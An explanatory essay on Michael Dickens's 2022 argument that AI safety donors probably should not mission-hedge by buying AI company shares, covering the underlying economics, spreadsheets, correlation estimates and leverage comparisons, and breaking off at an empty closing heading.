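# “Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress”: Michael Dickens's argument and Philip Trammell's view of mission hedging

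## Mission hedging and the case for applying it to AI

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* is an essay by Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who writes mainly about how donors should invest. It was published on 23 August 2022 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it can do the most good. Some people had asked whether AI safety donors should buy shares in AI companies for this reason. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) came sooner than expected, the shares would presumably rise sharply just as safety research needed the money. Dickens concluded, with 70% confidence,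 that donors probably should not do this.

Dickens wrote the essay alone. Philip Trammell, an economist who also writes about philanthropic investing, discusses mission hedging separately and much more briefly in a post about how much financial risk donors should take.

Dickens asks where a donor's next dollar should go, given what donors hold now, rather than what the ideal portfolio would be. Dickens also sets aside the belief that the market underrates AI as a reason to buy AI shares. That is a bet on mispricing, which appeals to anyone who wants to make money, whether or not they care about AI safety. A mission hedge has to be worthwhile even when the market prices the shares correctly.

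### Oil shares for a climate foundation

The standard illustration comes from *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, Hauke Hillebrandt's 2018 article on the same forum. A foundation whose only purpose is to prevent dangerous climate change invests its endowment in oil companies. If the world burns more oil than expected, the shares do well and the foundation has more to spend on a worse problem. If the world burns less, the foundation has less money but also less to do. Hillebrandt uses made-up numbers for an endowment of $1 million and two equally likely futures, and counts benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life.

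| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | |
| QALYs gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| QALYs gained with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The foundation with oil shares earns 30% less on average but does 11% more good. That advantage depends heavily on the third row, where money is ten times as useful in the hot world as in the mild one. If it were only four times as useful, the two portfolios would do equal good, and below four the diversified portfolio would do more.

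Hillebrandt argues that, under certain conditions, a donor should invest in whatever causes the activity the donor wants to prevent, such as tobacco companies for a public health donor, meat packers for someone who funds lab-grown meat, or technology companies for someone worried about AI. Ideally the company should cause the harm, because a company whose fortunes are only correlated with the harm may stop tracking it. Sales of medical devices, for example, may rise or fall regardless of what happens to the world's health. The company also shouldn't have hedged itself too thoroughly. Tyson, a meat packer, invests in plant-based burgers, which makes it a slightly weaker hedge for an animal welfare donor. Anyone who hedges also gives up some freedom to switch causes later.

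Hillebrandt was extending an idea of the economist Brigitte Roth Tran. Roth Tran (2015) had already used the term "mission hedging" in a working paper, and the final version, Roth Tran (2019), *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In the model, a foundation divides its endowment among assets. A shock then moves both the asset returns and the level of the bad activity that the foundation fights, and the foundation spends its money on reducing that activity. Roth Tran (2017), a version that the Federal Reserve Board issued between those two, works out what happens to expected utility when the foundation shifts a little money from asset k to asset j:

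change in expected utility = a₀ · Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a₀ · E[U_A] · E[r_j − r_k]

Here a₀ is the starting endowment, r_j and r_k are the two returns, and U_A is the marginal utility of money, the good that one more dollar would do. The second term means that a higher expected return is better. The first is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where 1 means lockstep and 0 means no linear relation.) If oil shares tend to do well in the years when an extra dollar is most useful, a philanthropist should invest more in them than their expected return alone would justify.

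For that to happen, a dollar has to do more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two ways this can be true. Damage may accelerate, as with habitat loss, where losing the last patch is far worse than losing the first. Or the remedy may work proportionally, as with an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit and so helps more people when there are more smokers. These fairly weak conditions are enough to show which way the foundation should adjust its portfolio. A small shift away from the portfolio that a purely profit-minded investor would choose barely lowers risk-adjusted return (otherwise that portfolio would not be the best one), while the gain from covariance begins with the first dollar. So the foundation should hold more of the objectionable firm than profit alone would justify.

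The result doesn't determine how much more to hold, and an extra 1% of the endowment and an extra 50% would both fit it. Roth Tran also adds drawbacks that the simple model leaves out, such as donors who stop giving or trustees who find the holding repugnant, and concludes that foundations have to judge case by case. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), Roth Tran confined the advice to foundations fighting a specific activity. The article excludes universities because their missions have little to do with climate change, so oil shares would not be a hedge for them.

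### From oil to AI

In the AI version of mission hedging, the mission target (the quantity a donor wants to hedge) is the pace of AI progress. The hedge asset is something like a basket of AI company shares.

An extra dollar for safety work would plausibly do more if AI progress is fast than if there are decades to spare, because safety researchers have less time, donors have had fewer years to build up funds, and an idea that one researcher misses is less likely to be found by another before it matters. This is less certain than in the tobacco case. A commenter under Hillebrandt's article pointed out in 2018 that a problem can become harder to solve as it grows. Hillebrandt similarly allows that it may become too late to address climate change, so that oil shares keep climbing while the value of a donation falls. With AI that point might come quickly. The hedge works only if there is a period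 when AI companies have become very valuable and safety money can still change the outcome, which is why Hillebrandt thinks it suits a slow takeoff, a gradual rather than sudden transition to very powerful AI.

Share prices also have to follow progress. Dickens questioned this in a July 2021 comment on the same article, using oil as an example. Higher production raises an oil company's share price only if the oil price does not fall to offset it and the extra revenue turns into profit instead of attracting competitors or raising costs. The same doubt applies to AI, since models could improve quickly while competition drives down their prices. The 2018 commenter had also imagined a scandal that foreshadows worse trouble with AI and lowers the companies' share prices, which would leave the hedger poorer just as the danger became clearer.

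Hillebrandt nonetheless counted AI among the most promising applications, partly because AI safety donors are often quite sure of their cause and so lose little by tying money to it. Whether they should hold more or fewer AI shares is still debatable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has described the general aim as having "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable". *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* quotes this line in presenting mission hedging as one case among several. If fast progress made safety money less useful, the same principle would imply that donors should hold fewer AI shares.

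### The spreadsheets of July 2021

Jonas Vollmer roughly quantified the AI case in a comment under Hillebrandt's article on 9 July 2021. Vollmer adapted Hillebrandt's spreadsheet to two worlds, one where transformative AI comes soon and one where it does not. In the first, AI companies return 20% a year for ten years, multiplying the money about sixfold, and a dollar is ten times as useful. In the second, AI companies do worse than the global market portfolio, a mix of the world's shares and bonds. Vollmer kept the overall expected return on AI shares no higher than the market's, so that the result would measure the value of hedging rather than of betting that AI shares were mispriced.

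The remaining assumption was logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth does the same amount of good. Relative risk aversion measures how fast the marginal utility of money falls as wealth grows. At 0, the millionth dollar does as much good as the first. At 1, the logarithmic case, a donor with twice the money gets half as much good from the next dollar, and at 2, a quarter as much. This decline limits the value of a hedge, because a hedge that pays off makes the donor richer in the world where money was supposed to be scarce. Under logarithmic utility, a sixfold gain in wealth offsets much of a tenfold advantage in the good each dollar does.

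With these inputs, the AI portfolio was worth as much as an extra 2% of return a year. Vollmer guessed that the mispricing bet would bring more than this if the market does neglect short timelines. Vollmer also warned that the estimate was quick and included no check of how the result changes with the inputs.

Dickens then lowered the AI portfolio's return in Vollmer's model to account for volatility, the standard deviation of yearly growth. A basket of AI shares is concentrated, so it is more volatile than the whole market, and volatility reduces compound growth. A portfolio that gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next ends at 91% of its starting value, while one with swings of 15% ends at about 98%. The compound return is approximately the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility. Dickens gave the market and the AI basket the same average yearly return, with volatility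 of 15% for the market and 30% for the basket. If the market compounds at 5%, the basket then compounds at 5% + 1.1% − 4.5%, or about 1.6%. Cutting the AI portfolio's return in Vollmer's model from 4.7% to 1.3% turned the benefit of 2% a year into a loss of 1.1%.

Dickens was only about 60% confident that he had set up the calculation correctly, and he showed that changing one assumption could reverse the result. If money is 100 times as useful when AI comes soon, instead of ten times, the hedge is worth an extra 24% a year even at the lower return. Whether hedging was worthwhile therefore depended on a multiplier that nobody in the thread had measured.

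Vollmer replied that an investor could offset the extra risk by investing less in stocks overall, and expected a fuller model to reach a similar conclusion. Hillebrandt cited a finding that fifty randomly chosen stocks capture 90% of the benefit of full diversification. Dickens answered that fifty stocks picked because they all depend on AI are not random, which seems right. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, another post on the forum, chip and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value in a single July.

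A donor willing to bear that much risk could instead use leverage, which means investing borrowed money and raises both expected return and risk. On Dickens's figures, someone who borrowed a dollar for every dollar of their own and put both into the market would face 30% volatility, the same as the AI basket, and could expect roughly twice the market's excess return over the cost of borrowing. The hedge has to beat that alternative as well, and the comparison became central to the 2022 essay.

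On 30 July Dickens added a solver to the spreadsheet to find the best split between the two portfolios. The result was 91.8% in the global market portfolio and 8.2% in AI shares, using parameters that Dickens called "fairly arbitrary". Until then Dickens had suspected, on intuition, that other investments were so much better that the best portfolio would contain no hedge. The next day Dickens gave a 70% chance that the best portfolio contains some mission hedging, 50% that it contains at least 10%, and 20% that it consists entirely of mission hedging.

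That 70% can be consistent with the 70% in the opposite direction a year later. If donors already own plenty of AI shares, the best portfolio may include some hedge while the next dollar is still better invested elsewhere. Dickens noted in the 2021 comment that people in the EA community tended to be heavily invested in technology companies, mostly by accident, and that a deliberate hedger might look for something less popular among them than Google or Tesla, such as Nvidia.

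### Whether owning the shares helps the companies

All of this assumes that buying AI shares does not affect AI progress. If it speeds up progress, the donor's investment makes the problem worse.

The risk that a mission-hedging investment does harm depends largely on what the donor buys. A donor who buys existing shares on the stock market pays another investor, and the company receives nothing, whereas seed money gives a startup cash it might not have found elsewhere. Hillebrandt recommends mission hedging only where markets are efficient, as the stock market roughly is, and warns that funding a harmful startup can do damage that would not otherwise have happened. Buying newly issued shares resembles funding a startup, even when the company is large, because the money goes to the company.

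Buying existing shares could still help a company indirectly by raising its share price, which would make it cheaper for the company to raise capital later. Roth Tran reviewed the evidence and found some support for an effect on prices, but less for an effect on what companies do. Joining the S&P 500 index, which brings in many new buyers, can raise a company's share price by up to 3%. But share price explains little of how much a company invests once researchers account for its underlying prospects. One theoretical model implies that ethical investors would need to make up at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before it switched to cleaner technology. Companies that depend on raising equity respond more strongly to their share price, so investors have reason to be careful with any AI company that needs outside money to build its data centres.

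The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a conclusion less favourable to hedgers. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argued that selling shares in harmful companies can be a cheap way to reduce what they do, and that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective. The logic resembles Roth Tran's in reverse, because near the profit-maximising portfolio a small sale costs the investor almost nothing, so even a slight effect on the company comes nearly free. This also means that a foundation's small size relative to Google does little to settle whether it should hedge. A small holding does little harm and provides little hedge, so the donor needs to know the ratio of harm to hedge.

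When Vollmer raised Christiano's analysis in April 2020, Hillebrandt accepted that the first unit of divestment is free but said that costs rise from there. He added that companies with plenty of cash do not need the stock market to fund their work, and that donors could use the money better. Christiano had suggested that an investor might give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5, which Hillebrandt rounded up to ten to one for the sake of argument. Vollmer calculated that, at that rate, donors would sacrifice around $10 billion to reduce the largest technology companies' output by 1%, and could probably find a better use for the money. Vollmer leaned towards thinking hedging the stronger consideration, but still found Christiano more convincing on whether share sales affect companies at all. The $10 billion figure applies to large-scale divestment, so it does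 not rebut Christiano's point about the first dollar.

Dickens also reports an unpublished estimate by Jonathan Harris, drawing on a 2019 paper by Betermier, Calvet and Jo, that divesting has a positive but negligible effect. Dickens admits to understanding this area only weakly, but still thought it at least plausible that the direct harm of investing outweighs the benefit of the hedge. The 2022 model leaves this effect out. If investing does speed up AI, including the effect would have strengthened the case against the hedge.

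## When the next dollar should go into AI shares

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* starts with donors who want to sell what Dickens calls the legacy asset. This is a concentrated holding, such as a founder's shares, that carries more risk than its expected return justifies. The donors sell a little of it and can use the proceeds to buy either the mean-variance optimal portfolio or AI shares, the hedge asset. The mean-variance optimal portfolio is the mix of assets with the best expected return for its risk, and the donors would choose it if they cared only about money.

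Dickens gives each of the three assets an expected return, a volatility, and correlations with the other assets and with AI progress, the mission target. He assumes that donors as a group start with half their wealth in the optimal portfolio, half in legacy assets and nothing in the hedge. A utility function converts each combination of wealth and AI progress into an amount of good. The model then calculates whether the next dollar would raise expected good more in the optimal portfolio or in the hedge. Dickens leverages both to 30% volatility, so neither gains an advantage just by being riskier.

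### The next dollar and the ideal portfolio

Dickens asks where the next dollar should go because donors can't switch to an ideal portfolio right away. Many have money in assets they can't sell quickly, and many don't think much about how they invest. Dickens expects the EA community to take at least ten years to move from its current investments to the best ones.

The two questions can have different answers. If donors could rearrange all their investments at once, borrow without limit and pay no interest, the model would allocate 5% to 24% of their wealth to the hedge and 296% to 538% to the optimal portfolio, where anything above 100% means borrowing. If they could invest at most twice their wealth, the model would allocate all of it to the optimal portfolio and none to the hedge, even with the inputs most favourable to hedging. Most donors borrow nothing, so they are far from the point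 where the model would include the hedge.

A small sum should go entirely into whichever asset does more good at the margin. The choice depends on what like-minded donors own, and would change if they invested better. Dickens doubts they ever will, because he expects them never to use enough leverage. But a donor who controls most of the money in a field can't treat the overall portfolio as fixed, so the ideal portfolio matters more for them.

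### What a hedge is worth

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does 2 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. AI shares return +30% in the fast case and −10% in the slow case, or 10% on average. A dollar invested in them becomes $1.30 in the fast case, which does 2.6 units of good, and $0.90 in the slow case, which does 0.9 units, for an average of 1.75. A safe asset that returns r in both cases does 1.5 × (1 + r) units on average, so it matches the shares when r is 16.7%. The hedge is therefore worth 6.7 percentage points of return on top of the shares' 10% average.

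Those 6.7 points are a covariance. In the fast case a dollar does a third more good than average and the shares return 20 points more than average. In the slow case both fall short by the same amounts. A third of 20 is 6.7. Jonathan Harris, whose unpublished work on divestment Dickens cites, uses the same idea in *When to diversify?*, a post from November 2022:

expected good = current wealth × expected good per dollar × (1 + expected return + covariance)

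The covariance is between the investment's return and the good a dollar does, measured relative to its average. Harris calls it a "mission-correlated return" because a donor can add it to the financial return. Harris warns that a model with only two scenarios can't generally match all the averages, variances and covariances of the real quantities. The example shows why a hedge has value but can't be used to estimate how much.

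Doubling the good a dollar does in both cases, to 4 units and 2, would leave the tie at 16.7%. This is why the expected pace of AI progress cancels out of Dickens's main model. A donor who comes to expect faster progress may have good reason to give more to AI safety, but a dollar from AI shares and a dollar from bonds become more useful by the same proportion. Only surprises favour one asset over the other, so someone who knew exactly how fast AI would progress would have nothing to hedge.

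The example leaves out what the donors already own. Suppose their existing portfolio also returns +30% or −10%, which makes them 44% richer in the fast case than in the slow one. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, the value of the hedge falls from 6.7 points to 1.4. At 2, the value is slightly negative, because the donors already have so much AI exposure that adding more would pay off when they need the money less.

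### A rule for comparing assets

Dickens's program calculates expected utility numerically. The following rule is a reconstruction that approximates it for small changes, when the good a dollar does is proportional to AI progress. Donors should buy the asset with the highest value of:

expected return + covariance with AI progress − (relative risk aversion × covariance with the donors' existing portfolio)

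The rule agrees with the formula that Dickens derived in April 2022, in the essay that introduced the framework. That essay considers a hedge with no expected return of its own and no correlation with the rest of the portfolio. Donors should keep buying it until its covariance with AI progress equals risk aversion times its covariance with their portfolio, which by then includes the hedge itself. The ideal holding is therefore:

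(correlation with AI progress × volatility of AI progress) ÷ (relative risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

With a correlation of 0.25, volatilities of 20% for AI progress and 18% for the hedge, and risk aversion of 1.5, this comes to 18.5% of wealth, the same figure Dickens reports.

The rule also shows roughly how good a hedge has to be. In Dickens's cautious version, the optimal portfolio is the global market portfolio, which returns about 12% a year at 30% volatility after the cost of borrowing. AI shares return about 8% at the same volatility. They make up part of the 4-point gap because they overlap less with what donors already own, half of which is the market portfolio. If donors hold that half at the same leverage, the smaller overlap is worth 2.7 points at a risk aversion of 2. The remaining 1.3 points have to come from covariance with AI progress. In the optimistic version,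 the optimal portfolio is a factor portfolio (one tilted towards traits such as cheapness and recent gains) that returns 19%, so the gap starts at 11 points.

At a risk aversion of 1.5, the hedge would need 2.0 points instead of 1.3. The essay lists 1.5 among its inputs, but its appendix defends 2 as generous to hedging. The reported break-even points for the global market portfolio fit 2 better.

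Dickens acknowledges that the assumption about existing holdings also favors the hedge. Real donors probably have less than half their wealth in the optimal portfolio. If they held only legacy assets, AI shares would overlap with their wealth more than the market portfolio does, and the hedge would need 5.8 points.

Harris's estimates suggest that this overlap can matter far more than the hedge. Harris puts the mission-correlated return on AI shares at about 1% a year for AI safety donors (range 0.4% to 3%). For a risky company that makes up 30% of all EA donors' combined wealth, the figure is −10% (range −24% to −2%). If such a company fails, many donors become poorer at once and each remaining dollar matters more, but anyone holding the same shares has less to give. Harris's post appeared just after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest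 donors.

The estimate for AI shares draws on Dickens's research, so it isn't independent support for his numbers. Harris still thinks a donor focused on AI risk, with fairly low risk aversion, might plausibly hold 20% of a portfolio in AI shares. Donors who plan to support whichever cause looks best at the time have less reason to do so, because they will struggle to find an asset that tracks such a broad mission. Harris describes this kind of approximation as most reliable over short periods and for investments that aren't too volatile, so it is poorly suited to a volatile investment like AI shares held for decades.

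Ordinary hedges are easier to justify than mission hedges. Dickens compares the donor with a baker who has a 10% profit margin and whose only cost is wheat. A 5% rise in the wheat price wipes out about half the baker's profit, so insurance against it is worth a lot. But if AI progress is 5% greater than expected, a donor's dollar becomes only 5% more useful, assuming the good it does is proportional to progress.

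### How AI progress changes the value of a dollar

Dickens calls the utility function "a weak point in my model" and admits to having "basically made up" the candidates. The main one makes the marginal utility of money proportional to AI progress. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it amounts to:

U = −b / W

Here b is AI progress and W is the donors' wealth. The good done by one more dollar is b / W², which doubles when AI progress doubles. Utility cannot rise above zero, however rich the donors become. Dickens wants this ceiling because the most money can do is ensure that transformative AI goes well.

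Dickens first used this function for problems like climate change, where a carbon-removal machine plausibly works about twice as well in air with twice as much carbon dioxide. The size of the ideal hedge depends heavily on this proportionality. If the good a dollar does rose only with the square root of AI progress, the covariance with AI progress would have half as much weight in the rule above, and the ideal hedge would be half as large. If it rose with the square, the weight and the hedge would both double.

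Dickens justifies the function for AI by comparing safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the one that solves the problem, and researchers try the most promising first. If AI arrives soon, they will have tried few ideas, so the next one is still promising. If it arrives late, they will have moved on to less promising ideas, and somebody else would probably have found a crucial idea anyway. Dickens concludes that the value of a draw is inversely proportional to the time remaining.

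The urn analogy supports the direction of this effect better than its size. Exact inverse proportion would follow if, for example, researchers drew ideas at a steady rate and the hundredth idea were a hundredth as promising as the first, but the analogy doesn't require that. Dickens notes that the argument also assumes a very large urn. In a smaller one, doubling the number of draws less than doubles the chance of finding a given idea, and he thinks a more accurate version of the argument would make hedging look worse.

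### When faster AI makes money less useful

Dickens points out that transformative AI may simply go well or badly, whereas climate damage is a matter of degree. In an all-or-nothing version of the model, transformative AI arrives after an unknown amount of AI progress. Utility is 1 if researchers have done enough safety work by then, and 0 otherwise. An extra dollar matters only if it makes the difference between too little safety work and enough, so it is most valuable in scenarios where the work would otherwise fall just short.

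That could happen in either case. If the field would finish comfortably in a slow world and narrowly miss in a fast one, donors should hedge. If it would narrowly miss in a slow world and have no chance in a fast one, money is more useful when AI is slow, so donors should hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor would, or even bet against them. Dickens calls this mission leveraging, because the donors have more money when their mission is going better. If the numbers in the two-state example are swapped, so that a dollar does 1 unit of good in the fast case and 2 in the slow, AI shares with a 10% average return are worth no more than a safe return of 3.3%.

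Dickens sets this version aside partly because its answer depends heavily on guesses about AI timelines and how much research is needed. He also says people generally believe that extra safety research is worth more when less of it gets done. But this common belief doesn't answer someone who thinks a fast transition would be hopeless. On this model, such a person should want fewer AI shares even if they are the perfect hedge.

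### Wealth that grows until AI arrives

Dickens's remaining version, "compound-until-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), makes time itself part of the calculation. Wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and each dollar has some diminishing chance of solving the safety problem. A simple reconstruction, again with a risk aversion of 2, is:

U = −1 / (W × e^(gT))

W is wealth today, g is its yearly growth rate and T is the number of years until transformative AI. A slightly higher growth rate raises utility in proportion to T / (W × e^(gT)). T is in the numerator because a better return has more years to compound when transformative AI arrives later. Donors with more time also end up richer and need the money less, which is why T is divided by their wealth at that point, W × e^(gT).

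If wealth grows at 7% a year, an extra point of return is worth about 40% more when AI is ten years away than when it is five years away, and its value peaks at around 14 years. An AI share that rises sharply because transformative AI is five years away has only five years to outperform. Over short timelines, higher returns are therefore worth more when AI arrives later, the reverse of what a hedger needs.

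*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that longer timelines may offer more scope to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because money, researchers and knowledge all have longer to grow. But if everyone else's resources grow too, a dollar that arrives just before transformative AI may still do more good when AI progress is fast, because there are fewer others to do the same work. A dollar invested today, however, has longer to multiply when progress is slow.

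Dickens found no reasonable inputs that made the hedge the better use of the next dollar under this function, although it was only slightly worse with the most favourable ones. Only absurd inputs favoured it, such as a volatility of 300% for the hedge asset. The ideal portfolio could still include a hedge. Using April 2022 forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which put the median arrival of AGI 22 years away, Dickens calculated an ideal allocation of 124% of wealth to the optimal portfolio and 18% to the hedge. Less favourable inputs gave 164% and 6%.

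Dickens thinks this function may be more accurate than the main one, but he uses the main one for the rest of the essay because hedging at least has a chance of being worthwhile under it. Neither function covers when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who builds up a stock of safety research and influence while the remaining capital grows. It also allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, after which the philanthropist knows the arrival date and tries to spend everything before then. A mission hedge would be most useful if AI shares rose at or before such an alarm and researchers could still use the money.

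## How well AI shares track AI progress, and what the model concludes

The hedging benefit is a covariance, so it equals the volatility of AI shares times the volatility of AI progress times the correlation between them. Share prices give a fair estimate of the first. For the other two, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* relies on rough proxies, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

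### How volatile AI progress is

The proxy with the most data is industry revenue, which has little to do with AI. Dickens measured how much revenue growth varied from year to year in each of 66 industries from 1973 to 2013. He gave larger industries more weight because industries with only a few small companies have very erratic revenue. The average volatility was 17.6%, or 19.9% for growth relative to the whole market. These figures are useful only if AI progress is about as erratic as a typical industry's revenue.

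Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, come closer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected scores from 1984 to 2019 on tasks such as chess, Atari games and image recognition. Dickens averaged the yearly improvement across tasks and found a volatility of 15.4%. Volatility was almost the same in 2015–2019, although the average improvement was 40.6% a year in that period and 10.7% a year overall. However, the database covered only chess until 2003. The writer Gwern also argues that benchmarks reveal almost nothing about how close AGI is. Dickens replies that a hedge only needs AI shares to follow true progress, whether or not benchmarks do. He is right, but the volatility of true progress remains unknown.

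Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are the most relevant proxy but have the least data. Dickens converted each forecast into a rate of progress by dividing one by the number of years remaining, so a forecast of 20 years becomes 5% per year. On Metaculus, the rates varied by 8.9% between forecasters and by 4.3% over time. The variation over time matters more to a hedger than the disagreement between forecasters, because an investment pays off when expectations change.

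The three kinds of proxy average 13.7%. Dickens also tried the growth in the size of AI models, which implied 7.4% to 51% depending on how strongly performance improves with size. He trusted the benchmarks more because they measure performance directly.

### From progress to share prices

A donor worried about climate change wants more money when the world burns more oil, but an oil future pays when oil becomes more expensive. In *Mission Hedgers Want to Hedge Quantity, Not Price* (2021), Dickens explains why quantity and price don't always rise together. If more people buy cars, demand for oil increases, which raises both. If companies discover a new oil field, supply increases, which raises the quantity but lowers the price. Similarly, an AI safety donor wants to hedge AI capabilities, not the price of using a model. Much AI progress resembles the new oil field because it lets companies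 offer the same capability more cheaply.

Shares are a more promising hedge than futures because revenue depends on quantity as well as price, though Dickens had already doubted that extra revenue would reach shareholders. He tested the oil case and got contradictory results, which he said left him confused. World oil consumption had a correlation of 0.85 with an energy share fund and 0.83 with the S&P 500, so oil shares tracked consumption barely better than the whole market did. Consumption had a correlation of 0.67 with oil futures prices, but a different pair of series for production and price gave −0.21.

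He seems to have compared levels instead of yearly changes, which may be part of the explanation. Oil consumption and share prices both rose over three decades, and two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Cumulative oil production, which can only go up, had a correlation of 0.81 with the S&P 500.

The correlations in the 2022 essay are much weaker. Across industries, the average correlation between share returns and revenue was 0.21, which fell to 0.04 after Dickens subtracted the market from both. No index of AI companies went back far enough to test, so he used semiconductor shares from 2008 onwards.

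| Measure of AI progress | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 | Semiconductors minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Model size, by computing power used in training | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Model size, by number of parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens concluded that there was no reason to hedge with semiconductor shares, because the S&P 500 worked about as well. The results in the last column, for a donor who buys semiconductor shares and bets against the rest of the market, are more favorable for hedging, and the two figures for model size are well above zero. But each correlation is based on at most fourteen yearly observations, so its standard error is roughly 0.3, which is too large to distinguish a useful hedge from a useless one. When Dickens started the series in 2012 instead of 2008, the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress turned negative.

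Dickens therefore had to guess how strongly a carefully chosen basket of shares could correlate with AI progress. He put the upper limit at 0.5 and thought 0.4 more likely. In April 2022 he had considered correlations as high as 0.9 plausible. He thought a simple basket would reach 0.3 at best. An investment bank could in principle sell an "AI progress swap" that tracked progress closely, but Dickens expected it to cost too much. There might also be nobody to trade with. When Jonas Vollmer suggested creating markets in the quantity of oil, another commenter replied that even futures on US house prices go untraded on most days.

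### How good the hedge has to be

Dickens ran the model with several combinations of volatility and correlation. The table shows the correlation above which AI shares beat the global market portfolio, alongside the threshold from the previous section's rule.

| Volatility of AI progress | Dickens's result | Rule, risk aversion 2 | Rule, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 (0.2 is too low) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
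| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5% | no plausible value | 0.87 | impossible |

After the allowance for AI shares' smaller overlap with what donors already own, hedging has to supply 1.3 points of return at a risk aversion of 2, or 2 points at 1.5. It supplies:

0.30 × volatility of AI progress × correlation

If AI progress has a volatility of 20%, a correlation of 0.22 is just high enough to justify mission hedging at a risk aversion of 2, while a risk aversion of 1.5 requires a correlation of about 0.33. Only a risk aversion of 2 reproduces Dickens's results, so the 1.5 in his main list of inputs is probably a mistake.

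At the average volatility of 13.7%, AI shares need a correlation of 0.32 with AI progress to match the market portfolio. Dickens thought a simple basket of them could reach 0.3.

Hedging does worse than the factor portfolio in every case. The factor portfolio returns 19%, which leaves the shares 8.3 points behind even after the allowance for overlap. It tends to do slightly worse when AI progresses quickly, which slightly helps the hedge. Even so, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, hedging makes up only 3.6 of those points, and a perfect correlation would raise that to 6.6. This result depends on Dickens's forecast that cheap and recently rising shares will keep outperforming, and he included the market portfolio for readers who doubt that forecast.

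Two assumptions may make the market portfolio look easier to beat than it is. Dickens assumes it has no correlation with AI progress, although he measured a correlation of 0.15 between the S&P 500 and AI benchmarks. Raising the market portfolio's correlation by 0.1 raises every threshold by 0.1. The thresholds also fit the rule only if donors already hold the market portfolio with leverage, and Dickens says almost nobody does. If they hold it without leverage, the difference in overlap shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.2. Hedging must then contribute 3.8 points, which would require a correlation of 0.63 even at 20% volatility.

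One of Dickens's results doesn't fit the rest. At the 51% volatility from his highest estimate of model size, he reports that hedging needs a correlation of 0.4 to beat the market portfolio, but the rule gives less than 0.1. The result would make sense if he had assumed the market had a correlation of about 0.3 with model size, which is within the range he measured for the S&P 500.

### Donors who cannot borrow

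Ordinary investing beats mission hedging mainly because of leverage. Dickens concedes that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge with their next dollar. He doesn't think such donors hold most of the money, because wealthy donors can borrow against their investments and others can buy funds that use leverage internally.

The concession may be too generous. Without leverage, the market portfolio returns 5% at 9% volatility and AI shares return 7% at 25%. Suppose donors hold half their money in that portfolio and half in legacy assets. By the rule, at a risk aversion of 2, the extra risk of the AI shares offsets 4.2 points of return. The shares return 2 points more, so hedging has to add the other 2.2. With a correlation of 0.3 and a progress volatility of 15%, it adds 1.1. That is about enough at a risk aversion of 1.5, and more than enough under logarithmic utility, where the extra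 risk offsets little more than the extra return. An ordinary stock fund would also return about 7% without leverage, so some of the apparent advantage comes from owning shares instead of bonds.

The leveraged alternative is also risky. Dickens calculates that the US stock market, leveraged to 30% volatility, would have lost 96% of its value between 1929 and 1932. A well-diversified portfolio would have lost about 85%. A donor who sold partway through would not earn the returns that make leverage look attractive.

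Dickens leveraged both the market portfolio and the AI basket. A commenter who had first thought the basket was unleveraged still suggested that it might make sense to leverage it further, since it is meant to pay off only if AI takes off. More leverage increases the hedging benefit of each dollar, but it increases the risk in the same proportion, and the donor could take that extra risk with the market portfolio instead.

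### If progress becomes more erratic later

Most of Dickens's volatility estimates are based on past data, so they would not reflect a sudden acceleration shortly before transformative AI. In that case, hedgers could make a great deal of money and spend it on safety. Dickens says this would require a slow takeoff, a large rise in volatility, and enough time afterwards to use the money. He gave a fast takeoff a 70% chance, though forecasters on Metaculus gave a slow one a 69% chance.

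The rise might not need to be very large. With a correlation of 0.2, AI shares beat the market portfolio once the volatility of AI progress passes about 22%. Beating the factor portfolio would require volatility of about 92%.

Under Dickens's method of converting forecasts into rates of progress, volatility might rise as the expected date of AGI gets closer, even if forecasters' revisions stay the same size. When forecasters expect AGI in 22 years, bringing the date forward by two years raises the implied rate of progress from 4.5% to 5%. When they expect it in six years, the same revision raises the rate from 16.7% to 25%. The 4.3% estimate dates from when the median forecast was 22 years away, so it would be too low for donors who now expect AGI within a few years. Those donors also have less time to spend what they earn.

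### Betting that the market is wrong

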